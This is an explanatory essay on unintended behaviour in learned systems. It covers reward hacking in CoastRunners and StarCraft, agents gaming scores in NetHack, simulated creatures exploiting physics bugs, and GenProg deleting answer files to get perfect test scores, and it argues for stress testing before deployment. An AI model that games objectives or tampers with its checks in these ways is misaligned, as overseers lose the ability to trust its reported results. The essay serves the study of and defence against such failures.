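# Unintended behaviour of simple learned systems and the case for testing before deployment

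## How learned systems come to do what nobody intended

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error rather than from rules written by hand. Many spam filters are learned systems, as are some game-playing programs and some of the formulas hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk. Designers build programs this way because many tasks are easier to demonstrate or to score than to describe. But the finished program may do well by the designers' measure without doing what they wanted, or may do what they wanted only while conditions stay as they were in training. Both problems occur in programs small enough to run on a laptop.

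### Three ways of learning

In supervised learning, the designers start with examples whose answers they know. For a spam filter, these are old emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A very simple filter has one parameter, or weight, for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and marks the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. The weights are arbitrary at first. A training program runs the filter on the examples, computes how far its answers are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The word "winner" ends up with a high weight, and a colleague's name ends up with a low one.

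Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, using a score instead of right answers. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. At first the agent acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Because the algorithm adds up reward over time, the agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

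Evolutionary search works like breeding. The designers generate a population of candidates, say two hundred random body plans for a simulated creature, test each one, and rank them by a fitness score. The program discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes mixing two parents, and tests the new generation. Nobody needs to know why a candidate did well for the process to continue.

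In all three, the designers choose the number that guides the search. This number, called the objective, is agreement with the labels, total reward or fitness. The designers' intentions affect the result only through the objective, the examples and the design of the model.

### Two places where things go wrong

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes between what designers want, the objective they write down, and what the system then does. Its example is also a robot with a mug. The designers want the robot to move the mug reasonably fast without breaking anything. They write down a formula that penalises slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place, and gives some encouragement to keep a distance from other objects. This formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The system can fail because the formula doesn't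 capture what they want, because training produces behaviour that doesn't match the formula, or both.

An invented cleaning robot, similar to the fictional office cleaner in Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, shows how a learned system can come to do what nobody intended. Its designers want clean floors, but cleanliness is awkward to measure, so they give the robot more reward the fewer specks its own camera sees. The robot tries vacuuming, and the reward goes up. One day it stops by chance in front of a bare white wall. The reward jumps to its maximum without any vacuuming, and the learning algorithm reinforces the actions that led there. After enough training, the robot drives straight to the wall and stays. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, but the floor is still filthy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists other routes to the same reward,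 such as disabling the robot's vision or covering the mess with something opaque.

Suppose the designers now scrap the camera reward and pay an inspector to check the floor after every round. The reward is the share of the dirt removed, which closely matches what they want. They train the robot in forty offices, all with pale floors and dark crumbs, and it does very well. Then they send it to a house with a dark rug in the hall and spilt flour on dark kitchen tiles. It vacuums the clean rug repeatedly and never touches the flour. In the offices, "go to the dirt" and "go to the dark patches on a pale floor" produced the same movements and the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured the rule the designers meant.

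One way to tell these failures apart is to check how the bad behaviour would score on the objective. The robot at the wall gets full marks, while the robot on the rug would score close to nothing if it were inspected. Amodei and colleagues make the distinction in terms of data. They argue that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, while a system with the right objective can still go wrong because its training data were too few or badly chosen. Training in forty more varied houses would probably fix the rug problem, but it would not help with the wall.

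The distinction between a badly specified task and bad generalisation is less clear than the example suggests. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task, so by their definition the choice of the forty pale offices is a specification error too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can also have both problems, when the designers write down an imperfect goal and the system then generalises badly from it. The distinction is still worth keeping because someone who mistakes one problem for the other will spend money on the wrong repair.

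### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

The wall is a case of specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real instance from a task of stacking toy bricks. The researchers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick upside down, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without the harder task of picking the brick up and placing it.

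Economists met this general problem long before. Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The same thing happens with the cleaning robot's picture, which seemed a sensible measure because a clean picture goes with a clean floor when a robot behaves in ordinary ways. Training also searches through unusual behaviour and keeps whatever scores highest, including the rare behaviour that produces a clean picture but leaves the floor dirty.

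A better search algorithm can therefore make matters worse. A weak algorithm might never find the wall and would keep vacuuming, which is roughly what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective where a weaker one would have stayed closer to the intent. Random mutation and a fitness score are enough to produce such behaviour, so it does not require the cunning that words like "gaming" and "hacking" suggest.

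### Brittle generalisation

The rug is an example of a different kind of failure, brittle generalisation, in which a system performs well on its training distribution but breaks down under a distribution shift. The training distribution is the set of situations the system meets in training and how often it meets each. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and what the system meets in use, such as a new building, a new season or a different mix of the same cases.

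A learned system can behave in unintended ways because it loses its competence, or because it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent. The agent moved through a simulated landscape and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They then restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot past every obstacle as skilfully as before and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe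 the reward.

In this experiment, the competent failure was worse than an incompetent one would have been. An agent that wandered at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the follower ended far below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises a practical concern about systems that plan ahead using a model of their surroundings. A more accurate model should make such a system more competent, but if its estimate of what is worth reaching is skewed, better planning only makes it reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

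More varied training can help. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, and so gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period without monsters and did not make this mistake.

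"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues require only that the system does some identifiable task well, not that it has an inner desire or a stored representation of an aim. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that goal misgeneralization resembles the behaviour of classifiers that rely on unreliable features. Such a feature is usually called a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The stock example is grass, which appears in most photographs of cows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognise cows in a meadow but fail on a cow at the beach.

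### Why the usual test misses both

Designers usually test a system before use by shuffling the available examples, training on most of them (the training set) and holding back the rest (the test set). This reliably catches memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on the test set. But shuffling also ensures that both sets come from the same distribution, so any shortcut that works on the training set will work on the test set too.

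Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on a held-out test with the same layout, so you can't tell from a high score which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned location. A stress test is a test like this one, under conditions chosen to expose failure rather than to measure average performance.

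The same thing happens with data that people actually use. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of true and fake news in which every true article came from a single news agency and the fake ones came from other outlets. Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, and a simple word-weighting classifier still had an F1 score of 0.98 on held-out articles. (F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct; 1 is perfect.) On a separate collection of fact-checked claims, the same classifier and two others scored an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Some of that drop may be because the claims are much shorter than news articles. But a larger language model that scored 0.9995 in validation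 also dropped to 0.69 on articles from the original collection about unfamiliar topics, with the proportions of true and fake held steady.

A held-out test guarantees average performance on future cases from the same distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that two versions of a model can pass such a test and still make very different predictions. Its example is an epidemic model with two adjustable numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data fix only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early counts. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the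 peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. Holding back some of the early counts as a test would not distinguish the pairs, because both predict those counts too.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real genetic data. They built 1,000 linear formulas to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The formulas performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. A formula's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

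Tests can miss specification gaming because they usually score the system by the same objective as the training did. If the camera robot were tested in ten new offices, it would find a wall in each and get a perfect score. Someone watching would notice, and Rudner and Toner say that crude cases usually come to light well before deployment. They worry more about subtle cases that appear only after a long time or at large scale.

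### What "simple" means

A simple system here means one that has a narrow task, a small model or a short objective, and that does not understand what its designers want. The robot at the wall has no concept of a clean floor to compare with its camera image, so it is not disobeying anyone.

A specification problem can take months to detect even when the system's task is narrow. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The tool learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to find out. How far Amazon used the ratings is unclear. Rudner and Toner, whose brief includes this case, think that specification problems in simple, circumscribed uses are unlikely to cause major harm, because people will often detect them quickly and the damage from the rest will be limited.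 That is a reasonable expectation for a robot in one office, but Amazon's tool is a harder case.

Automated cars, discussed later, only partly fit the description, because driving is a narrow task but the systems that do it are not small.

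## A racing boat that scored points instead of finishing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. In 2016 researchers at the AI company OpenAI added the game to an internal set of racing games used to measure reinforcement learning algorithms, and they used the game's score as the reward. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in the OpenAI blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the team assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

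The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score averaged 20 percent higher than human players', and was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The boat kept to the rules of the game, unlike the simulated creatures in the next section that exploited faults in their simulators. Clark and Amodei don't report how many agents they trained or how many ended up in the lagoon, so we can't use this case to estimate how often a reward like this leads to unintended behaviour. However, it is easy to work out why circling scored well.

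### What the lagoon was worth

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually count a later reward for less than an earlier one. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Take γ = 0.99 and some invented scores. A boat in the lagoon collects 3 points at once and 3 more every 10 steps, for ever. The whole stream is worth

3 + 3γ^10 + 3γ^20 + … = 3 / (1 − γ^10) ≈ 31.4.

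Suppose the designers add a bonus of 50 for finishing, and the finish line is 100 steps from the lagoon. At the lagoon, the bonus has a discounted value of 50 × 0.99^100, or about 18.3, compared with 31.4 for circling. An agent that maximises discounted reward therefore keeps circling, even though the bonus is more than sixteen times the reward for one lap. Finishing yields more only if the bonus exceeds 31.4 / 0.366, or about 86.

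That threshold depends on the track as much as on the reward. If the bonus stays at 50 but the finish line is 40 steps away, finishing is worth 33.4, so the boat leaves the lagoon. If the finish line stays where it was but the targets take 20 steps to reappear, circling drops to 16.5, and finishing is again worth more. If the targets never came back, the lagoon would be worth 3 points. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about the real game. With a slightly different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle, so nobody can judge a reward without looking at the environment too.

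A bonus of 50 remains too small if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.999, endless circling is worth so much that the threshold rises to about 333. At γ = 0.95, the bonus for finishing is discounted so heavily that the threshold is about 1,260. The original 0.99 is close to the most favourable value for finishing. To set the bonus correctly, a designer would have to think of the side lagoon and know how fast its targets reappear.

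### Shields that grow back

The boat's reward came with the game, but something similar happened with a reward that researchers wrote themselves. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side has its own learned agent, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat. One available reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The default reward instead gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning.

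They had a good reason to reward damage. According to *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested a new learning algorithm on these battles, learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard in most of them. But some enemy units have shields that absorb damage and regrow if left alone for a while, and the reward counted damage to regrown shields too. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare units they could have killed, let their shields recover and then attack the shields again.

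The 2021 paper followed this behaviour through training. Its agents controlled three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are stronger at close range. The network was small, with two layers of 64 neurons. After a little training, it won almost every battle by shooting and retreating. Later, the average reward rose quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable. Someone watching only the reward curve would have thought training was still improving.

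*SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the challenge, explains that the reward is scaled so that a battle should give at most 20 in total, but regrowing health and shields can push the total higher. A total above 20 is an easily checked warning that agents may be collecting reward for the same damage twice, although a team could also exploit regrowing shields for a while and stay under the limit.

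The same learning algorithm produced a more useful surprise in another battle, where six Zealots faced 24 weaker Zerglings. The designers had suggested holding a narrow passage, where the enemy's numbers would matter less. The agents instead sent one or two units to draw most of the enemy away and die, while the rest hid in a corner and later attacked from behind. This strategy won battles, but a rule against unexpected strategies would have excluded it along with the earlier one.

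### Camping in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must descend about fifty levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Wins are too rare to serve as the only reward, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises with kills, gold and depth. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which made the game available for such research, already questioned whether the score was enough to train an agent to win.

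Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that the competition's organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Many teams pursued score at the expense of progress. Some kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters, and two of the leading neural-network entries appear to have left the first level only by accident. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. The best entry had a median score of 5,300, while human games that end in a win average 6.98 million.

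Dharna and colleagues describe this as agents learning to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters. The organisers' report only partly supports that. It describes the restriction to the top levels as intentional, and the three best entries overall were hand-written programs. The best entry in the neural-network category used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring. So people did at least some of the gaming, as Goodhart's law would predict when a prize depends on a score. Agents trained on the score in the 2020 paper went deeper, with those playing a monk reaching level 5.4 on average. NetHack is good evidence that the score is a poor stand-in for winning, but it is weaker evidence than the boat or the shields of what learning algorithms do when trained on such a score.

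Researchers still use the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on it but also reports a separate measure of progress, because a higher score doesn't always mean an agent is closer to winning.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

The researchers found the loopholes in these games after training. Osei (2026) deliberately included one in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The world is a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. In each of 40 steps, the robot can move one cell, vacuum, or cover the dirt beneath it with a rug. It carries one unit of dirt at a time and has to take it to the bin. Osei wants the dirt in the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts every cell that doesn't look dirty, including cells with a rug over the dirt.

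The sensor score is easy to misread because it starts at 20 and can't go above 24. The bin never counts, and four cells start dirty. A score of 23 means that three of those four cells no longer look dirty.

Osei first compared two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, made no deliveries and scored 24.0. The other took dirt to the bin, made an average of 3.6 deliveries and scored 23.9, so the sensor score barely distinguished the two. Osei then trained a network with two layers of 128 units on one fixed layout, using changes in the sensor score as the reward, plus small hints for moving towards dirt or the bin. The trained robot covered two cells and delivered nothing.

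To fix this, Osei added a penalty of 2.0 each time the robot covered dirt, and the same penalty if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a cell earns 1 from the sensor, so the robot now loses 1 overall each time it does so. Osei also added 20 recorded episodes of proper cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two units.

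Osei's accounting identity connects the sensor to the deliveries. Count one unit of cost for each covering and one for a load still in the robot at the end. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has gone into the bin, under a rug or into the robot, so

rise in sensor score = deliveries + cost.

If designers could cap the cost at K, deliveries would be at least the rise minus K in every episode, but Osei didn't train a robot under such a cap. The identity also requires each unit of dirt to have exactly one fate, and Osei doesn't assume that it holds in other environments.

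The identity makes it possible to check the reported results:

| Robot | Final sensor score | Rise from 20 | Reported rise | Deliveries | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sensor alone | 23 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with penalty and demonstrations | 23 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first row doesn't add up. Either the final score was 22, or the robot was also holding a third unit of dirt at the end and the cost was 3. It delivered nothing in either case, so the main finding still holds. The second row is consistent, but this robot covered nothing, so its cost of 1 must come from a load it picked up and never delivered. Osei nevertheless describes its behaviour as free of abandonment.

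Discounting may explain the undelivered load. Osei used γ = 0.95, so a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later counts for only 2 × 0.95^14, or about 0.98, slightly less than the 1 point the robot earns by picking up the dirt. A penalty twice as large as the gain can therefore fail to deter the robot if it comes late enough.

The experiment is best treated as an illustration because it has only one training layout and one reported run for each robot. It also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the demonstrations. In an earlier version, the program overwrote the demonstrations during training, and deliveries fell back towards the unpenalised robot's level, so the penalty alone may not have been enough.

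### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Osei knew both loopholes in advance and could assign a value to each. A proxy with no loopholes would be better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a proxy exists. They use "policy" to mean a complete rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A scores higher on the proxy and B scores higher on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

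Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot only has to choose which rooms to clean, the proxy is not hackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

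The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, which gives 1 point on the proxy and 1 for the owner. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well, which gives an average of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. A therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner is better off with B.

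Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A constant proxy is useless for training. The proof works because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Small changes in a policy's probabilities can make some actions slightly more frequent and others slightly less, and two rewards with genuinely different weights will rank some of these changes differently.

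The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. It doesn't hold if we consider only a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as the attic-and-bedroom proxy was before the coin was introduced.

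This standard is very strict because a single pair of policies is enough for a proxy to fail it, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find either. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for nearly every proxy, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong.

### More capable agents

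In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and then scored them on the true reward, the one they actually cared about. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

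One of the sudden changes happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there, which can raise the average speed. In an invented example, if twenty cars all travel at 50 km/h, the average is 50. If one car stands still and the other nineteen go at 60, the average is 57, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

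Krakovna and colleagues had argued that a stronger algorithm can do worse under a slightly wrong objective, and these results support that argument with some measurements. Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. Finer control over the cars lowered the true reward in a traffic task, and longer training lowered it in one version of Riverraid, after an initial period in which both rewards rose together. The proxies were not obviously bad. In most of the cases that the researchers checked, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, even in the trained networks, with the average-speed proxy as the exception.

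However, four of the nine proxies caused no drop in the true reward as networks grew. In one of these, the researchers rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks both flew better and scored more points in the game. Two of the five failures depend on what counts as the true reward. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's health risk but count as failures because the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger pandemic network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but it counts as a failure because restrictions before visible illness are politically damaging. Someone with different priorities could call both results improvements, though the three traffic failures are harder to dispute.

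### Are these just badly written rewards?

A sceptic could call all of this ordinary human error, since the algorithms maximised what they were given and the designers should have given them something better. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that if the purpose is only to test how well an algorithm maximises a score, finding a loophole is a good sign.

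In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can add hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best, provided the hints have a particular form. Osei used this form for the hints in the gridworld. The designer gives every situation s a number φ(s), such as the boat's progress along the course, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The boat gains reward by moving forward and loses it by moving back. Over a long run, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted sum of the hints approaches −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting point, whatever the boat does, so endless circling earns nothing extra. The same idea would work for the shields, by subtracting reward from the agents when a shield regrows. The boat would still need a proper reward for finishing, since the hints only help it find behaviour that the main reward already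 favours.

The sceptic is right about where the fault lies and that it is often fixable, but most of these repairs are easy to see only after someone has watched the agent misbehave. OpenAI's team made a reasonable assumption about a racing game. The StarCraft designers had the correct reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but recommended another because agents could hardly learn from it. The NetHack organisers knew that the score could diverge from progress, but they still needed a way to rank entries that never won. More care would have helped in each case, but the designers would still have needed a proxy.

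OpenAI suggested relying less on hand-written rewards. An agent could imitate people, who nearly always try to finish the race, or people could rate its behaviour as it trains. The agent could also learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei note that this last method can also fail, because an agent trained on games in which driving off the road carries little penalty might treat it as unimportant in a more dangerous setting.

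The sceptic's reply is more reassuring if someone finds the mistake before it does damage. This is easy in a game, because people can see the boat circling on fire and can compute its win rate. Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or pandemic policy, people may observe the true reward rarely or never. Pan's team tried to detect gaming without the true reward by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller network that people had already checked. Every detector they tried had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task, which is not much better than guessing.

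## Simulated creatures and robots that exploited the simulator or the observer

Some learned systems, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, have scored well by exploiting errors in their physics simulator or limits on what a human judge can see. Researchers shared such stories by word of mouth for years, until Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). They chose 32 of the most striking from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such behaviour can occur but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

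### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. Their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and toppled over. The centre of a 10-metre pole moves 5 metres sideways when the pole falls flat, which averages 0.5 metres a second over the trial, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Some creatures added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to fall before the measurement began.

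Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using the highest point reached by the centre of gravity as fitness. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that never moved. To rule out the tower, Krcah changed the measure to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some scores then rose almost tenfold. Krcah watched these creatures and saw that they were long poles with a heavy head, which scored highly without jumping by kicking off, falling head first and swinging their foot high into the air.

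### Errors in the physics

Sims's swimming creatures exploited an error in the simulator's arithmetic. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps of length Δt and treats speed as constant within each step. For a frictionless spring that swings with angular frequency ω, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, though the energy should stay constant. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a spring that swings about once every three seconds (ω = 2) gains 4% more energy in a second. A spring that swings ten times as fast ends the second with about 50 times its original energy. By twitching small body parts quickly, Sims's creatures shot through the water at impossible speeds. After Sims patched this and a similar bug in the handling of collisions, evolution produced creatures that moved within the laws of physics.

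Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Fixing this required more damping on contact with the ground, a larger minimum size and a new rule for the length of the time steps.

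In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Controllers scored highly if they put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This looked suspicious, but Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. The fault was in the simulator. Some of the evolved controllers braked so violently that the force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing. The episode led to proposals for deliberately using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

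### A program that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. Its fitness score is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

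In another experiment, the researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which they kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program gave every candidate full marks when the files were missing. The researchers dealt with such cases by rewriting the score or forbidding certain actions, and GenProg then produced working repairs.

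### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning agents also find errors of this kind. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they could drag and lock in place. The hiders earned 1 point for each time step in which no seeker could see any of them, and otherwise lost 1. The seekers received the opposite rewards. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

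The earliest arena had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards behind it forever, so they always won. According to Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the project, this happened only rarely. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside. A hidden agent earns 1 point a step, so it now lost a net 9 points on each penalised step.

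The teams then developed a series of strategies against each other. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. A person standing on a box could not do this, because they would have only the box to push against. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent could grip the box beneath it and move the box along with itself.

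The hiders responded to "box surfing" by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter. Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the game, and count it both as one of six strategies that emerged and as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment. The hiders also found that they could push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of play.

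The reward was a poor guide to what was happening, because each team's score also depended on how well the other played. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers also tracked how far objects moved, but box surfing increased box movement only slightly.

### A humanoid that slid on its hips

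In a standard simulated task, a two-legged humanoid must move forward as fast as it can, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a set height. The limit saves computing time but also helps define what counts as walking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced similar rules in its experiments because ending a trial when a robot falls gives the agent information about the task, even if it never sees a reward.

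Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the height limit and told Dharna's team what happened. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible. Without the limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. This was hardly a failure for the researchers, who had removed the limit to see what would turn up, but a designer who still expected walking would not have got it.

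### A controller trained inside a model of Doom

People wrote the simulators in all these cases, but in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to act as the simulator. They used a task from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. An earlier version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), gives these times as about 60 and 20 seconds.

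A neural network learned from recordings of random play to predict what would happen next in a video game. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller that practised only in the network's imitation of the game. In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped monsters from firing during some games and made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks worked only because the imitation was imperfect. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which is like letting a player see the game's memory.

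Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder by adding randomness to the predictions. A setting called the temperature controls how much.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

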